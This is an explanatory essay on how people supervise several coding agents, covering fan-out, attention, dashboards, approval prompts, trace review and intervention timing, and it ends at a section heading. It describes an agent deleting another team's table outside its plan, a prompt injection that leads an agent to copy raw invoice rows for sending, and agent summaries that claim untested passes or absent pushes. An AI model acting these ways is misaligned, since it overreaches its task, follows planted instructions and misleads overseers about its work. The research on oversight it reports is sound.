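Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the resulting limit as:

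fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes before it needs the developer, who takes 3 minutes to read its work and reply. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1, or 5 agents. While one agent works for 12 minutes, the developer can attend to four others for 3 minutes each and then return to the first. Each agent takes up 20 percent of the developer's time, so five take up all of it. A developer who wants to spend half the day on their own code can supervise two or three.

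A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If an agent took 24 minutes to do the same work instead of 12, fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but the developer would get no more work from nine slow agents than from five fast ones.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot ran by itself before it reached its goal or got stuck. Real users left robots alone for less time. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals when they didn't trust it with long ones.

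Counting the time until a coding agent asks for something can overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. If the migration's agent runs for 90 minutes without a question and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the formula gives 31 agents. But the agent deleted another team's table in minute 55, and it would have looked productive the whole time.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, working out what to do and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If each additional agent adds half a minute to every interaction in the example, the limit falls from 5 agents to about 3.7. Olsen and Goodrich thought recalling each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

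Time spent reviewing the finished change also counts as interaction time. A 90-minute session with six 12-minute stretches of agent work and six 3-minute interactions has a fan-out of 72/18 + 1, or 5. If the developer then spends 18 minutes reviewing the change, the fan-out drops to 72/36 + 1, or 3.

### Why agents wait even when there are only a few

Five agents fit into the 15-minute cycle only if their requests for the developer's attention never overlap. In practice, two agents may need the developer at once, and later none of them needs anything for ten minutes. The developer can't save that idle time for when requests overlap.

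A queue with one server and a fixed number of agents shows how much this matters. Suppose working periods still average 12 minutes and interactions 3, but both follow an exponential distribution, in which many times are short and a few are very long. The developer answers agents in the order in which they stop. With *N* agents, the probability that nobody needs the developer is:

*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *k*)! × (3/12)^*k*], summed from *k* = 0 to *N*

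With five agents, the developer is idle about 20 percent of the time and busy the other 80 percent, completing 0.267 interactions a minute. Each agent therefore gets one interaction every 18.7 minutes on average. It spends 12 of those minutes working and 3 interacting with the developer, which leaves an average wait of 3.7 minutes.

| Agents | Average wait | Agents working, on average | Agents waiting, on average | Developer busy |
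|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 min | 2.2 | 0.3 | 55% |
| 4 | 2.4 min | 2.8 | 0.6 | 69% |
| 5 | 3.7 min | 3.2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 8 | 9.8 min | 3.9 | 3.2 | 97% |

Going from five agents to eight raises the average number working by only 0.7 and more than doubles the time an agent waits for the supervisor. One person can't keep more than four agents working on average, however many they supervise, because each 3-minute interaction is followed by 12 minutes of work.

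The developer may become overloaded before the agents' delays become a problem. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit would allow four agents in this example, not five.

Real waits would be shorter than those in the table if agents needed help at more regular intervals. They could be longer if a developer starts several similar tasks together, because the agents may all stop at the same time. An agent that can do other work while it waits loses less time.

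### When nobody notices that an agent is waiting

The queue model assumes that the developer knows at once when an agent stops. Cummings and Mitchell tested how well this holds for people. Twelve participants, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Participants rerouted the drones when circumstances changed and approved certain actions. Each did one session with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13.

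The researchers divided the drones' waits into three kinds. Waits averaged 81.5 seconds when the operator was working on that drone's problem, 35.0 seconds when the operator was finishing with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. The last kind made up 63 to 72 percent of all waiting time.

Cummings and Mitchell then added the queueing and unnoticed waits to the interaction time in the fan-out formula:

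fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waits) + 1

This lowered the predicted limit by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how the software helped the operator. The drop was 36 percent with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even with much of the work automated, operators still overlooked drones that needed attention.

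Another version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing, so their drones waited longer during busy sessions. A developer could similarly spend too long rearranging tasks on a dashboard while an agent waits. Each version had only three users, so the percentages are rough, but the experiment gives good reason to think that supervision involves more than handling a queue of known requests.

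Suppose the developer takes 4 minutes on average to notice that an agent has stopped. In the queueing example, an average of only 2.8 out of five agents are then working at any time, about as many as with four agents and a developer who notices immediately. The revised formula gives a stricter limit of 2.7 agents because it counts the unnoticed wait as time the developer spends on that agent, even though the developer may be helping another agent or writing code.

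### Where people look

Even a developer with time to spare can look at only one agent at a time. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so supervisors must decide which agents deserve scrutiny. Foster offers no data on how people decide, but aviation researchers have studied how pilots divide their attention between instruments. Their SEEV model uses four factors to predict where people look.

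| Factor | Meaning | With several coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How strongly something catches the eye | A blinking badge gets more looks than a grey label |
| Effort | How hard it is to look there | A hidden window gets fewer looks than one beside the editor |
| Expectancy | How likely new information is | An agent that posts updates every minute gets more looks |
| Value | How much the information matters | An agent with access to the shared database deserves more looks |

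Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report that the model's predictions of how pilots would divide their attention in a realistic 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with how they actually did. An extended version predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the aircraft's automatic modes, with correlations above 0.95. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) developed a similar version to predict when pilots would miss unexpected, inconspicuous events outside their central vision. Missing such events has contributed to many accidents.

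Nobody seems to have tested the model on people supervising several coding agents, whose windows hold text rather than dials. The migration's agent works quietly in a window behind the others, so it isn't salient, takes effort to check and gives the developer little expectation of seeing anything new. If the model does apply, only the agent's value would draw the developer's attention, and a busier agent fixing button colours could get most of the looks. Designers control salience and effort, so they could keep the agent with database access always in view and give it the most prominent warnings.

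### Rules for choosing the next agent

Software can also choose which agent the developer attends to next. Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to select the next robot. The system can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may reach an urgent case too late. It can summarise all the robots and let the person choose, which gives better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or it can estimate which robot needs help most and show that one.

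Sending the operator to whichever robot seems to need help most can work worse than checking the robots in turn if the estimate of need measures the wrong thing. A robot with a broken wheel makes no progress, so a rule based on lack of progress would keep sending the operator to a robot they should abandon. The same rule might keep showing a developer a coding agent that is stuck on a missing password.

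When agents can do nothing but wait for an answer, a good rule is to divide the points each agent loses per minute of waiting by the minutes needed to answer it, and to start with the highest result. Suppose agent A loses 1 point a minute and needs a 1-minute answer, while agent B loses 4 points a minute and needs an 8-minute answer. A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. B loses 4 points if the supervisor answers A first, whereas A loses 8 points if the supervisor answers B first, so A should go first even though B is more urgent. The rule becomes unreliable if agents can search for their own answers while they wait, as in the model by Wang, Liu and Wang.

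A rule like this also covers only agents that have stopped. An agent about to delete a table is still working, so a display that sorts agents by waiting time would put it at the bottom. A developer needs separate rankings for agents that are losing time and agents that could do damage.

### Learning what to highlight

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, tried to build software that highlights what a supervisor doesn't already know. Their simulated display shows eight values for each of four delivery drones, such as battery level, wind speed and whether the rotors work. The software learns which of the 32 values to highlight through reinforcement learning, trying actions and using a score to improve its choices.

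Training on real people would take too long, so the researchers simulated the supervisor's gaze. A model trained to predict where people look on such displays selects which value the simulated supervisor sees. The supervisor remembers every other value as last seen, so that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

The score falls when the supervisor's beliefs are wrong, especially about important values. A mistake about whether a rotor works counts 100 times as much as an equal error in a drone's distance from its target. Each highlight also subtracts 500 points for every step it stays on screen. A wrong belief about a rotor subtracts 100 points a step, so a one-step highlight is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five steps of that error.

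In one case, a drone encountered dangerous wind just as its failed rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor but not the wind speed. The simulated supervisor looked at the wind speed and then the rotor, and the software removed the highlight although the wind was still dangerous. A fixed rule that highlights every danger for five seconds might have drawn attention to the wind and away from the rotor.

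In these early results, Klößner and colleagues describe examples instead of measuring an average improvement, and they haven't tested the software with real users. It sometimes failed to highlight a value when it probably should have. Adapting it to coding agents would be harder, because a glance can show that a rotor has stopped but not why an agent considers a table unused. The software would need to detect what the developer had understood, not just which window they had looked at.

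### How developers run several sessions

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft in June 2026. Half were research interns, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. Participants estimated that 45 percent of their coding involved several sessions at once and 49 percent involved a single session. Three sessions was the most common setup, reported by eight participants. The most that participants had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, though one also described sending small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

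Participants mostly started a second session to fill the time they spent waiting for the first. This could leave them with no free time. One participant, who ran five or six sessions, was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and compared it to coding full-time again.

Long and colleagues grouped what the participants did into five practices, which they call PILOT:

- **Planning.** Participants split large goals into smaller tasks and wrote down the relevant files, limits and criteria for success. They often chose one main task to follow closely and others to check later.
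- **Isolating.** Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't change each other's files. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- **Logging.** Seven kept text files of decisions and results, because they forgot what they had told each agent.
- **Observing.** Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.
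- **Triaging.** Participants looked for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long.

The tools they used gave only faint signals for the last two practices. Participants watched for a spinner in a terminal tab to stop, or for a change in the Claude logo or Copilot's blinking dot. A stopped spinner could mean that an agent had finished or that it needed an answer, and participants often found that an agent had been waiting unnoticed. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. This fits what Cummings and Mitchell found with drones.

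Three sessions is a sensible number in the queueing example, where it leaves the developer with 45 percent of their time free. The interviews show how many sessions these early users had settled on, but they don't show whether two or five would have got more done.

### What ParallelPilot changed

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs beside a developer's usual coding tools. Before the work starts, it looks for tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. During the work, it records each session and writes summaries. A dashboard sorts tasks into done, running and next. A running task is blue, one that needs attention blinks yellow, and one that its agent reports as complete is green until the developer confirms it. A button opens the agent's terminal, where the developer can reply.

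Sixteen people from the same company tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes to work on six small programming jobs, called tickets, with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to work on six tickets from a different project with GitHub Copilot alone. The researchers varied which tool people used first and which project they used it on.

| Average per person, unless stated | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
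|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

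With ParallelPilot, people completed 63 percent more tickets per minute and used about one more agent at peak, and 14 of the 16 preferred it. The small gains in control and redirecting agents were not statistically significant. A study of 16 people could have missed a modest improvement, but any gain was evidently much smaller than the gain in noticing. Nine people found the agents' output equally easy to verify either way, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it harder.

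Some participants explained why better awareness hadn't given them more control. Two said that when they switched between sessions by hand, working out what each agent was doing refreshed their memory of it. They did this less often with the dashboard, so they knew less about an agent's work when it needed correcting. Another felt inclined to keep the plan moving and was less likely to inspect an agent's work closely.

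### What twenty-minute tasks can show

The experiment is good evidence that planning and a shared display help people finish several small jobs quickly, but much weaker evidence of how many agents a person can supervise for a whole day. In 20 minutes, an agent that works for 12 minutes at a time would need the developer only once or twice. People also had little time to forget what they had asked for, and could not grow complacent after hours of good results.

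The participants also didn't have to review or merge code changes, so the study left out a large part of interaction time. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, but they didn't measure how many mistakes participants missed. Faster sessions could therefore have left more work for later review.

The extra agent at peak doesn't measure fan-out either. ParallelPilot's plan proposes a number of agents, so people may have used more because the software suggested it. The tickets also limited how many agents people could use. In each project, two tickets changed the same file and another two depended on each other, so no more than four agents could start without interfering with each other. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, which means there is no useful work for another agent even though the person could still supervise one.

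Long and colleagues tested the planner, records and dashboard as one package, along with a five-minute video about the five practices, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six reported applying what they had learned when they went back to Copilot alone, for instance by asking which tickets would change the same file. This probably reduced the measured gain, and suggests that developers could get some of the benefit from better planning without a new tool. Fifteen of the 16 participants were fairly new to parallel coding, so experts with their own routines might gain less.

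Olsen and Wood describe a more direct way to measure fan-out, which is to give people more and more robots until adding another no longer improves the result. For coding agents, researchers could give developers two, four, six and eight agents over several full working days, with enough independent tasks for all the agents. They would count only the changes that pass a careful review.

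## What should the interface show so that a reviewer finds errors?

A developer who looks at the right agent in time can still approve the wrong action. In minute 55 of the migration, the delete command is on the screen with no mention of the finance team's program beside it. In tests of different ways to present an agent's work, showing reviewers more of the relevant facts helped them refuse harmful requests, but a display that made traces faster to check also left people more confident in wrong answers.

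### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them that matters for their task. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is predicting what will happen next. *Soei* (2026), which presents a tool for observing coding agents, applies these levels to a developer who returns to a running agent and has to work out its state from long transcripts.

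| What the developer is reviewing | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission prompt | The exact command and the table it deletes | The agent didn't create the table and searched only one project for uses of it | Any other program that reads the table will fail |
| A trace | The deletion among 200 tool calls | The deletion depends on that one search | The agent will write its remaining code as if nobody needs the table |
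| A finished change | The new code, the test results and the missing table | The tests cover nothing outside the project | The finance report will fail tonight |

Most displays mainly help people notice what is happening. ParallelPilot's dashboard, for example, made it much easier to notice which agents needed help, but Long and colleagues found no clear gain in people's control over the agents.

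More detail doesn't necessarily help with the other two levels. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra detail about an agent's steps made its behaviour harder to understand. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that a display should be selective and provide relevant information when the developer has to judge or redirect the agent.

### An approval experiment with four interfaces

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer connects them with earlier steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks to send that file, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The request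 breaks the user's rule only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave 20 of them each interface. Every participant judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, which made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. The four interfaces were:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
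- **Exact action:** the description plus details such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** all of this plus the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order.
- **Consequence view:** the same facts as the full log, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated above the buttons.

In the invoice example, the consequence view showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the rule.

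| | Conventional prompt | Exact action | Full log | Consequence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95 percent credible interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The consequence view probably helped, but it may have made no difference.

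People with more information also refused more legitimate requests, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals could reflect general suspicion. But they also seem to have been better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from the approval rates, was about 1.3 with the conventional prompt, 1.6 with the full log and 1.8 with the consequence view.

People judged better with the consequence view, but each decision took twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and they reported a much higher workload. At 33 seconds each, the migration's 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes using the conventional prompt. A display like this therefore suits a few consequential actions, which a rule or a classifier would have to pick out first.

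The consequence view did not help when a violation depended on several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the consequence view and 7 of 30 with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of steps, and that a small diagram might work better.

Half the requests were unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how well the displays would work for reviewers with approval fatigue. The statements that participants read were also correct, but in practice software would have to produce them. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 when its record of events was complete and 51 when it was incomplete.

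### Four principles for an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues designed the consequence view around four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** Quote the original restriction, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** Take the tool, the item and the recipient from the software's own record, not from the agent's description, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
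3. **Combine the consequence.** State in one place what the action and the relevant earlier steps will do together.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Link each statement to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The study tested the principles as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. For the deletion in the migration, the fourth principle may matter most. The recorded events contain nothing about the finance team, so even a perfect summary of the agent's actions couldn't reveal that finance reads the table. But a prompt could show that the agent didn't create the table, found no use of it in this project and didn't search any other projects. The developer would then know to ask whether anyone outside the project uses the table before approving the deletion.

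### A faster display that left people overconfident

Reviewing a trace means finding an error somewhere in a long record, rather than approving or refusing a single action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works mainly in a web browser. Its trace lists the steps it took, with summaries and screenshots.

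In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it to be wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited summary and 65 percent with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with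 six and a half with the other two. Participants used the designs on different tasks, so this ranking is tentative.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A developer reviewing the migration could make the same mistake, because each step makes sense and the only error is that the search was too narrow.

In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the ordinary trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

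| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers, which people sometimes rejected with the ordinary trace. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display.

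The study had only 12 participants, so all of these effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it. The study could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

The display put a prominent green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace included a statement that the requirement was met, even if it wasn't. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have reassured people, which may explain the misplaced confidence. The consequence view avoided this problem by using recorded events and giving no verdict, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the full log.

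In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that turns a coding agent's recorded actions into a visual trace showing how the steps depend on each other. In a controlled study, people understood what the agent had done and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with conventional logs. The 12 practitioners the researchers had interviewed beforehand distrusted agents' summaries of their own work because these often described actions without evidence. VibeTrace and the consequence view both use recorded actions, which may partly explain why they did better, but neither study tested that feature separately.

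### What an agent's own summary leaves out

When a session ends, a developer usually reads the agent's own summary first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The study used a language model to split each summary into claims, then matched the claims to tool calls.

The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical summary made four claims. On average, the claims matched 9.4 percent of the actions. The same model scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when reconstructing the mix of actions from the summary alone.

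A summary should be shorter than the log and doesn't need to list every file the agent read, so these figures don't prove that the summaries were bad. Each claim could match only one action, so "updated 12 files" would count as mentioning a single edit. A more useful measure would be how often summaries mention actions that can't be undone. The sessions included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as forced changes to a project's history, but the researchers don't report how many appeared in a summary.

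The length of a summary is of little help in spotting trouble. Summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed its code than in other sessions.

Summaries also tended to look more like the agent's original plan, and less like what it had done, the further it departed from that plan. When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its summary matched what it had done. The comparison is coarse because it used only six broad types of action, but it is a reason for concern about the migration, since the deletion was never in the plan and a summary that follows the plan would leave it out.

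Some claims didn't match any action in the agent's log. One summary said that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the test files without running them. Others reported a push to the shared repository or a new pull request that didn't appear in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are. Their model classified 35 percent of claims as unsupported, but it agreed poorly with a person who checked a sample of 99. The model classified 67 percent of the sample as supported, while the person classified only 36 percent that way.

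An interface could treat an agent's summary as a list of claims to check, as *Soei* does with agents' reports. "Edited the migration script" would link to the edit, and "all tests pass" to the test run and its output. If the log contained no test run, the interface could mark the claim as unsupported. This would expose false claims, but reviewers would also need a separate list of deletions and other irreversible actions to find what the summary left out.

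### Checks that could not reveal the fault

A developer who ignores the summary and examines the code can still choose the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. The visible defects made the supplied checks fail with a comment that explained the problem, while code with silent defects passed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

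People easily identified the visible defects but fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent), even though most people looked beyond the supplied checks.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
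| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects by less targeted routes, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

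Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

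The researchers also used smart glasses to record where participants looked and a watch to measure their heart activity and breathing. None of these measurements reliably showed who would find a defect. Time was a better indicator. Tasks in which people fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it, and included a larger share of time without typing. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading would have caught more, but it suggests that software shouldn't treat a pause in typing as a sign of inattention.

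A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence at best that the effect fades.

The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, because success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. The tasks were small, and one participant said they felt low-stakes. Several participants might have been more careful with code that other people would use.

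### What a passing test proves

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result in the case tested. The code can still violate a requirement that no test covers, as with the silent defects. If the agent wrote the tests, they may also repeat its misunderstanding. For example, an agent that thinks refunds don't affect a balance could write a test that checks that the balance is unchanged after a refund, and its incorrect code would pass.

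Passing tests also don't show that anyone understands the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers who added features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot. The researchers counted how many of 136 tests each developer's work passed, then asked the developers to explain what they had done and how their solution worked. One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for the explanations, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed 31 tests but scored 10 for the explanations.

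The first developer's features mostly worked despite the developer's lack of understanding, which becomes a problem when someone has to repair the code or judge whether the tests were adequate. Such a large mismatch may be unusual, since test results and understanding agreed for the other eight developers, at least when the researchers split each measure into a high and a low half.

Beside "tests pass", a review screen could show which tests ran, who wrote them, which requirements they don't cover and whether the code has changed since they ran. Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest highlighting untested requirements, though they haven't tried it. In the migration, the screen might state that no test involved a program outside the project, which would be more informative than listing more passing tests.

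### More changes than people can review

A better display saves time on each review, but agents also increase the number of changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and by April 2026 it had nearly done so. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

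Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and pull requests got larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without a comment.

The rates at which developers undid merged changes or had to fix them later stayed flat. This is some evidence that quality held up, but it doesn't show that the lighter human review was as good as before. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people missed, or some errors may have gone unnoticed. At a flat rate, twice as many changes also means twice as many faulty ones. The data come from one company with generous access to AI tools, which the researchers consider an unusually favourable case.

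Public projects have similar gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found that 61 percent had no recorded review. Only about 16 percent had a recorded review involving a person, though maintainers may have read others without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have a human review. The difference disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

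Automated review can do some of the work, but developers reject most of its suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent of those from people. Human reviewers also needed 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

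A developer who has two hours a day to review ten pull requests can spend 12 minutes on each, but with 20 pull requests the average falls to 6. The developer could rush through all of them at that pace, or spend longer on those that could do the most damage.

Some developers already use AI to make that choice. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved attention and 13 percent to choose between pull requests. For the migration, a useful review screen would first show what the agent did to the shared database, including deleting the table, because the changed code doesn't show those effects. It could then show the requirements that no test covers, followed by the code.

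## When should a person step in, and does it work?

A reviewer who finds a mistake in a finished change can reject the change. During a run, however, the agent keeps working while the developer reads, thinks and types. An intervention, an act meant to change what a running agent does, works only if it comes before the harm and the agent responds to it.

### Five parts of an intervention

To intervene, the developer must notice that something may be wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and give a command. The agent then stops or changes course. Suppose the agent running the migration starts writing addresses in the wrong format in minute 20, while the developer is working on other code. The times below are only an example.

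| Part | In the migration | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The developer looks at the trace | 4 min |
| Understanding | They read the script and see the wrong format | 3 min |
| Deciding | They choose between correcting it now and waiting | 30 s |
| Acting | They type a correction | 20 s |
| The agent's response | It finishes the current command and reads the message | 10 s |

The whole intervention takes 8 minutes, and the agent will have to redo the code it writes in that time, which is tolerable. An intervention that slow would not stop the deletion in minute 55, which might take one second.

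Faster noticing would also save more time than faster stopping. A better stop button could save at most 30 seconds here, while an alert that cut the time to notice to 10 seconds would save almost four minutes. Neither change would be enough to stop the deletion in time.

An agent often finishes before anyone could step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works after a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. A developer who needs 8 minutes to step in can interrupt a long turn, but can only review the result of at least half of all turns.

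### What experiments with drivers show

Supervising an automated car is a similar job. In a typical experiment, the car asks the driver to take over, and researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent.

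People take longer to take back control when the situation isn't urgent. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who had been monitoring the car took a median of about 4.5 seconds, and those reading a newspaper took about 6 seconds. The slowest took more than 20 seconds.

People also need time to regain full control after they take over. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning responded sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse. A developer who rushes to stop an agent could similarly choose a bad moment, such as halfway through moving the records.

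These times are far too short to use for coding agents. Most of the experiments begin with a request to take over, so they exclude most of the time a person would need to notice a problem unaided. In the Tempe crash, the car made no such request, and the operator looked up about one second before impact. A developer may also have to read several files or ask another team to understand what an agent is doing, whereas a driver can see the road.

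Developers can take more time to decide than drivers on a motorway, whose cars keep moving while they think. Software can hold a delete command for an hour with little loss except time.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

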